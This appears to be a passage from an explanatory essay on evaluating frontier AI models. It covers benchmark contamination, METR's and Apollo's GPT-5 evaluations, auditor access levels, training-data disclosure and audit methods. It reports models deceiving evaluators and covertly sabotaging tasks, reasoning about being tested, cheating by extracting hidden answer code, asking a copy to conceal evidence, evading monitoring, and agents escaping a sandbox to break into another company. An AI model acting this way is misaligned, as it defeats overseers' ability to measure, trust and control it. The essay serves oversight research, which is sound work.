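| Detector, no concealment | 60% | 5% | 84% | 15% |
| Detector, with concealment | 10% | 5% | 46% | 29% |
| Long verbatim extraction | 10% | 0.01% | 99.8% | 28% |

With concealment, a negative result barely changes the evaluator's estimate of how likely contamination is, and even a positive result leaves it slightly less likely than not. A failed extraction is just as uninformative, but a single success would raise the probability of contamination to about 98%, even if extraction worked in only 1% of cases.

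Most of the membership tests on books and articles described earlier resemble the detector more than extraction. But even when a model recites a test question perfectly, that doesn't show how much training on it raised the model's score.

### Talwar's theory of evaluability

Outsiders often can't rule out contamination, so they might ask what a test can show when the developer may have trained on every question in it. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) considers this case. It assumes that the evaluator has a random sample of questions with correct answers and sees the model's answers to them, but knows nothing else about the model or its training. She wants to estimate the model's average score on all the questions that users might ask, weighted by how often they ask them.

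Talwar proves that the evaluator can accurately estimate a model's overall score only if a small number of questions make up nearly everything users ask. For example, two models might both answer every test question correctly, but one is right about everything else and the other is wrong about everything else. Their test answers are identical, so the evaluator must give both the same estimate. If the test questions account for 10% of what users ask, the true scores are 100% and 10%, and any estimate will be at least 45 points off for one of the models.

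If the test covers almost everything users ask, memorization isn't a problem. Talwar's example is a transit company's chatbot, which many people will ask for the price of a monthly pass. It doesn't matter whether the model worked out the answer or memorized it, and removing the question because it appears online would make the test worse. If 200 questions make up 95% of what travellers ask, a test that includes all 200 leaves only the remaining 5% untested.

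The evaluator can learn more by asking the model new questions, even if she doesn't know the correct answers, as long as a known rule connects them. Suppose a model is meant to multiply numbers by 7, and the test includes 7 × 23. The evaluator picks a random number, say 58, and adds it to 23 to get 81. She then asks the model for 7 × 81 and 7 × 58 and subtracts the second answer from the first. If the model can multiply, she gets 567 − 406 = 161, which she can compare with the answer in her test. A model that had memorized only the test would almost certainly fail.

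Computer scientists call this method self-correction. Talwar proves that it works for certain mathematical rules, such as whether the number of 1s in chosen positions of a string is odd. It still requires enough questions with known answers to determine the rule, and extra queries cannot make up for a shortage of those answers. It is hard to see how to apply the method to medical advice, where no formula connects one answer to another. Talwar loosely compares it to shuffling the options in multiple-choice questions, which exposes a model that has memorized "B" as the answer.

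Evaluators can avoid this difficulty entirely by using new questions with known answers, if the questions are a random sample of what users ask. By the usual formula, about 385 questions are enough to estimate a score to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

The impossibility result concerns the worst case, and few real models are right on the test and wrong everywhere else. Talwar also notes that old benchmarks can still rank models fairly well. When researchers collected new images for a popular image recognition test, scores dropped noticeably but the models' order stayed largely the same. An old benchmark is therefore more reliable for judging which of two models is better than for judging whether a model is safe enough to release.

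### The case for testing behaviour anyway

Behavioural evidence doesn't depend on the developer's honesty. An evaluator who finds that a model helps with a dangerous request can publish the prompt so others can try it. She also tests the system people use, including its filters and system prompt. Their combined effect would be hard to predict even from a complete account of the training.

To generalise from a passing result, an evaluator needs prompts that the model was not trained on. If a model refuses 200 such prompts, drawn at random from the kind of harmful request she cares about, she can be 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than about 1.5% of requests of that kind. If the developer had trained the model to refuse those 200, she could infer little about how it would respond to others.

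Evaluators can get fresh prompts by keeping a test private or writing new questions regularly. Dekoninck and colleagues discuss both options and their drawbacks. A private test loses its value if it leaks, and testing a closed model normally means sending the questions to the company that sells the model. Writing good new questions takes time and money, and changing the questions makes it harder to compare scores from year to year.

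New questions also don't help much if they closely resemble the old ones. Developers can train on earlier versions of a test, and Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments suggest that this could raise scores on unseen questions of the same kind without much improving the broader skill. Evaluators can check for this by testing the same skill in a different format. A much lower score on the second test would suggest narrow training, but as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out for tests of this type, evaluators would first have to show that the second test isn't simply harder.

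## What does disclosure add, and how far can it be checked?

Developers can answer questions about training that no test can settle, but evaluators mostly have to trust those answers. METR, a research nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, was in this position when it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025.

### METR's checklist for GPT-5

METR had three weeks with the reasoning version of GPT-5, according to OpenAI's system card. It assessed whether the model could speed up AI research more than tenfold, mislead researchers about its own abilities, or copy itself and survive outside human control. Its main measure was the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 15 minutes, up from 1 hour 30 minutes for OpenAI's earlier model o3. METR also used an automated monitor to check the model's reasoning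 in 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test).

METR couldn't rely on these results alone. In one run, GPT-5 identified the exact METR task it was working on. METR had taken no rigorous precautions against sandbagging and thought a sufficiently capable model could have undermined the evaluation. It believed current models were far from capable of this, unless GPT-5 was an unexpectedly large advance, and asked OpenAI for information that would help it judge whether that was the case.

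OpenAI's answers supported three assumptions. The last column explains why METR's tests couldn't establish each one.

| Assumption | What OpenAI asserted | Why testing couldn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to mislead the evaluation | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | A model trained to hide such reasoning would also produce clean-looking reasoning |
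| The model's ability to sandbag or sabotage research was not a large jump | METR's measurements fitted the trend in training compute, and OpenAI saw no particular reason to think the reasoning was harder to monitor | A model that was very good at sandbagging could hide that too |
| METR's results matched OpenAI's own evidence | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted them, and of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance | METR can't try techniques it has never heard of |

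OpenAI's system card reports that this information gave METR "much higher confidence" than it had in earlier pre-release evaluations. METR's own *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) also says that the answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

The answer "no direct training pressure" leaves room for indirect pressure, for example if OpenAI rewarded the model's final answers in a way that also changed the reasoning before them. A statement that OpenAI knows of no contrary evidence is weak support if OpenAI didn't search for it thoroughly. Outsiders can't examine the full wording of OpenAI's answers, because the published table only summarizes examples. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR removed from its public report: details and specific language from the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that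 METR sent OpenAI on 1 August. He said the redactions didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone.

Evaluators with access to an unreleased version of a model can also learn things they couldn't learn from the public version. Apollo Research, another evaluation organization, put GPT-5 in situations designed to tempt it into covert or deceptive actions. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 took such actions 2.46% of the time on average across 24 environments. A "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests, did so 28.36% of the time. Someone who tested only the released model would see the low figure but couldn't tell how much it depended on safety training. Apollo also found that GPT-5 often reasoned about the purpose of evaluations, so some of its good behaviour may have been an attempt to pass them.

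### Later evaluations

METR used a longer checklist in November 2025 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model. This time OpenAI also stated that it wasn't relying on the model for critical safety work and that the model couldn't perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. METR wrote that it had assumed all the statements were true and had not independently verified any of them.

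That evaluation took two weeks. METR sent its questions on 5 November and had answers to the most critical ones on 10 November. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version METR was testing, and METR collected its main results again before sending OpenAI a draft on 14 November. An outsider probably could not have discovered the bug, so this disclosure may have kept inaccurate results out of the report.

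Readers can check the arithmetic behind METR's estimate of what models OpenAI might have within six months, but not the confidential information that supports it. METR projected its past measurements forward and allowed for OpenAI having had similar models internally 60 days before release. This gave a pessimistic time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR adopted 20 hours as a cautious upper limit. METR concluded that this limit was justified after OpenAI gave it confidential information about these assumptions.

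OpenAI gave METR more access and information than before when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It provided the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw reasoning, instructions for running the model with OpenAI's programming software, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI also told METR about misbehaviour it had caught during internal use, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

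Even so, METR couldn't get a reliable time horizon, because Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success, and 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) with those attempts excluded. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

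METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had found and reported the misbehaviour. It also gave weight to OpenAI's policy of not training against the model's reasoning, because such training can teach concealment. But METR warned that it might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model could have learned to evade monitoring. METR thought no ordinary evaluation before release could rule this out, because doing so would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

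For both reports, METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says there was an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and that it changed no conclusions in response to their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluations as robust formal oversight. METR does not accept payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but METR still depends on companies for access.

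### How much access should evaluators have?

The best-known case for deeper access is *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024). They argue that an evaluator who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss failures that she doesn't happen to trigger. For example, ordinary prompts will almost never reveal a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only when it sees one secret phrase. With access to the model's internals, she can search for such failures much more efficiently, and with documents about its development she can work out where to look.

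An experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) supports this argument. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team limited to an API did not.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) turned the general argument into three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Each level includes everything in the one before it. Casper also co-wrote the paper.

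| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, raw reasoning, versions from different points in training, helpful-only versions, safety filters that evaluators can switch off | Topics excluded from the training data and risky topics included; assertions about internal tests; details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, log-probabilities, choice of sampling method | Detailed methods of internal tests; settings of the deployed system | At least 20 business days |
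| AL3 | Activations (the numbers a model computes internally) and gradients (how changes to those numbers or the weights would change the result) | Breakdown of the datasets and how the company selected them; full internal reports | More than 20 business days |

METR had three weeks, or about 15 business days, to evaluate GPT-5, which is too short to meet even the AL1 standard for time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

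Evaluators at AL1 and AL2 would get the same information about training data. They would learn what the datasets contain in detail only at AL3, so at the lower levels they would still struggle to find out whether a particular text or benchmark was in the data. Charnock and colleagues found no leading company that had disclosed more about training data than AL1 requires.

Evaluators get log-probabilities at AL2. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators could use them to work out a model's width, as Carlini and colleagues did, but suggest that contracts and controlled interfaces can contain that risk. A company can therefore withhold log-probabilities from the public to protect its secrets and still give them to a few evaluators. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for leading companies today.

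Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, start instead from how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Their levels cover the whole company, including its security and internal use of models:

| Level | Duration | Main evidence | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Tests through an API, and the company's own statements | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
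| AAL-2 | Months at least | Internal tests that auditors repeat, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | Problems in anything they didn't sample, and undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to models and data, continuous monitoring, records of all computing use | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

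They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, and say the top two levels aren't yet feasible. METR's evaluations most resemble AAL-1, because METR tested the models itself but accepted OpenAI's statements about training.

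### When does deeper access help?

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured what auditors gain from deeper access, more queries and more computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied all three resources in three tasks.

In one task, the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with different degrees of bias for this task. Deeper access reduced the auditor's error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger auditing network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest networks. This makes sense because the bias is a difference between average outputs, and more samples give a better estimate of an average.

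Another task was to detect a dishonest developer, who answers some queries with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.50, no matter how many queries she had. Raw scores (logits) raised the average AUC by 0.08. The model's last internal layer added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. These models were tiny, but the result suggests that a developer can make dishonesty much harder to detect by limiting an interface to the model's answers.

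The third task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters:

| What the auditor had | Average AUC |
|---|---:|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 |

Further layers added 0.01 or less each. But these auditors had trained on the kind of lie they were looking for, told by models instructed to deceive. On other kinds, such as a model pretending not to know the answer to a harmful question, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access. On one kind it fell to about chance, and access to more layers made detection worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the extra detail led the auditing networks to specialize in the lies they had trained on.

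They conclude that auditors can sometimes make up for limited access with more data or computing power. Charnock and colleagues argue instead that one aspect of access doesn't appear to substitute for another. Their example is a backdoor that is hard to find from outputs, even with the whole dataset. Both can be right if the answer depends on the task, since more queries help to measure an average but are a poor way to find one secret phrase.

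The experiments are a limited guide to policy. Each point in the paper's contour plots is the best of 64 runs on the test data, which probably makes the results look somewhat too good. The researchers varied access only to models' outputs and internals. They mention training data and company documents as possible extensions, so their results provide little evidence about the value of answers like those OpenAI gave METR.

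### Pirated books in two US lawsuits

Two copyright rulings from June 2025 show how much company records can add to what a model's outputs reveal. In Bartz v. Anthropic, the plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had given any user an infringing copy of their books, so the ruling did not decide whether Claude could recite them. Judge William Alsup noted that Anthropic had put filtering software between the model and its users. In Kadrey v. Meta, the parties tested for copying, and Judge Vince Chhabria found that Meta's Llama models would not produce more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book, even in response to prompts designed to extract the text.

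The evidence about how the companies got the books was far stronger. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies from Books3, Library Genesis and a third collection, and later bought and scanned printed books. Meta had also downloaded books from pirate libraries. The authors who sued obtained such facts through discovery, in which the parties to a US lawsuit must hand over relevant evidence.

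In Bartz, these facts affected the outcome. Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, but that this did not excuse building a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. In Kadrey, Chhabria ruled for Meta on training, mainly because the plaintiffs had not produced good enough evidence that it harmed the market for their books.

A plaintiff in Kadrey who had tested Llama herself would have found almost no sign of her book, although Meta had downloaded it. Liu and colleagues did recover long extracts from other models, but these were only circumstantial evidence of where the text came from. A developer's records are much better evidence of what it acquired, though an author normally has to sue to get them. They also don't show how much one book changed a model's behaviour.

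### What the law requires

The EU requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but the GPT-6 Astra example showed that a developer can fill in the summary form without naming individual websites. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threat of a fine strongly discourages developers from lying on the form, but gives them much less reason to be specific where the form accepts general descriptions.

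Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI offered to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including where the datasets came from, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The law sets no penalty, so enforcement would probably depend on California's general rules against unfair business practices. An author could learn from such a summary that a developer had used copyrighted books, but not whether her own books were among them.

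For evaluators, the most relevant text is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. It calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. As Charnock and colleagues read it, this normally means at least 20 business days. Evaluation teams should also get the system prompt, past test results and the training data where the risk and testing method call for it. For monitoring after release, outside evaluators should get the models' reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 is the minimum under the code but acknowledge that others may interpret "appropriate" differently.

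Reporting laws can also miss serious events. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this. The law covers only "critical safety incidents", a category limited to death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

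### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much more access than a normal customer or tester. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. According to the references in Goyal and colleagues' paper, Anthropic announced a partnership on embedded evaluation with the consulting firm Accenture that month, and in October Reuters reported a fight over what such reviews would make public.

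The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows why the terms matter. Goyal and colleagues describe it as the only external investigation, carried out by three researchers over six days in OpenAI's offices. The three researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report. Working on site probably let them see records that no customer could, but OpenAI still had a lot of influence over what they could look for and publish.

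Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators who have deep access with a larger number of outside auditors who have less access but more independence. The outside auditors could test some of the embedded evaluators' conclusions on the public model, but not those about training records or unreleased versions.

### Can evaluators catch a false answer?

A developer's assurance is weak evidence if the developer would give it whether or not it was true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer penalized a model for revealing bad intentions in its reasoning, and that an innocent developer would always deny this. A denial lowers her estimate to 7% if a guilty developer would deny it 30% of the time, but only to 18% if a guilty developer would deny it 90% of the time.

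Legal liability can make false denials less common. A developer risks more by lying under oath, or to a regulator that can fine it, than by lying on its website. But liability deters only lies that someone might discover, and it does little to prevent answers that are true but carefully limited, such as "no direct training pressure".

Tests of a model's behaviour can sometimes expose a false claim. If a developer denies training on a recent novel, and the model recites several pages of it, the denial is almost certainly wrong. If a developer claims that no known technique would greatly improve a test score, an evaluator who finds an easy one has good reason to doubt the claim. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors at AAL-2 compare statistical signatures to confirm that the model they examined is the one the company sells. Passing such tests gives only limited support to a claim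 about training, because developers can hide contamination and models can refuse to recite what they have memorized.

### Sampling the training data

An auditor can check a claim about training data by reading a random sample. If one document in 1,000 contains a benchmark question, a sample of 3,000 documents has a 95% chance of including at least one such document. Spiesberger and colleagues found close copies of test questions in real data at a rate of four in 10,000. At that rate, the auditor would need to read about 7,500 documents for the same chance.

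A sample is almost useless for finding a single book. If the dataset has ten million documents and the novel is one of them, a sample of 3,000 has a 0.03% chance of including it. The auditor would do better to search the whole dataset for the novel's text. A company could allow this without giving her a copy of the dataset. A search for exact wording would still miss paraphrases and rewritten test questions.

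Both methods assume that the company has given her the dataset it really used. A dishonest company could remove embarrassing files before sharing the dataset, or not disclose a later stage of training.

### Logs, hidden training and missing records

An auditor can find some omissions by comparing a company's disclosures with log entries chosen at random, so that the company doesn't control which entries she sees. She can also use compute accounting, which means tracking how the company used its computing power and checking whether that matches the training runs it reported. If the company's chips were busy for a month and it can't name a project that used them, she has found a gap to investigate.

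This works best for large training runs. Brundage and colleagues give an example of a finding at AAL-3: there were no undisclosed runs above an agreed threshold. A small amount of fine-tuning, such as the identity training for Tülu 3, could easily fall below that threshold and still change how a model behaves. Compute records also show how long the chips ran, but not what text they processed or what behaviour the company rewarded. To check those, auditors would need the training logs and code, and evidence that nobody had altered them.

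For the highest levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues propose comparing public documents with private ones, protecting employees who report problems, and paying rewards for such reports. Employees may know about a deleted dataset or a misleading answer that no surviving record shows. But they may know only about their own team's work, and they may report a problem after the model has been released.

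If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it (an "adverse inference"). They compare this with financial auditing standards, under which auditors can qualify or withhold their opinion when they can't get the evidence they need. AI companies can often cite trade secrets or security, so someone independent would have to decide which refusals are justified.

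### Keeping secrets without hiding the evidence

Many confidentiality concerns have practical solutions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors read sensitive documents on company premises or on monitored computers, and that different auditors see different parts. Software can also let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights and without the company seeing her questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, PySyft, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

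The public still has to trust whoever saw the evidence. An auditor can make that easier by publishing what she asked for, what the company refused, which answers she checked, and who could edit her report. METR did part of this when it wrote that it had not verified OpenAI's statements and that OpenAI could have blocked some of its conclusions. Readers can therefore accept METR's measurements and treat the claims about training as OpenAI's own.
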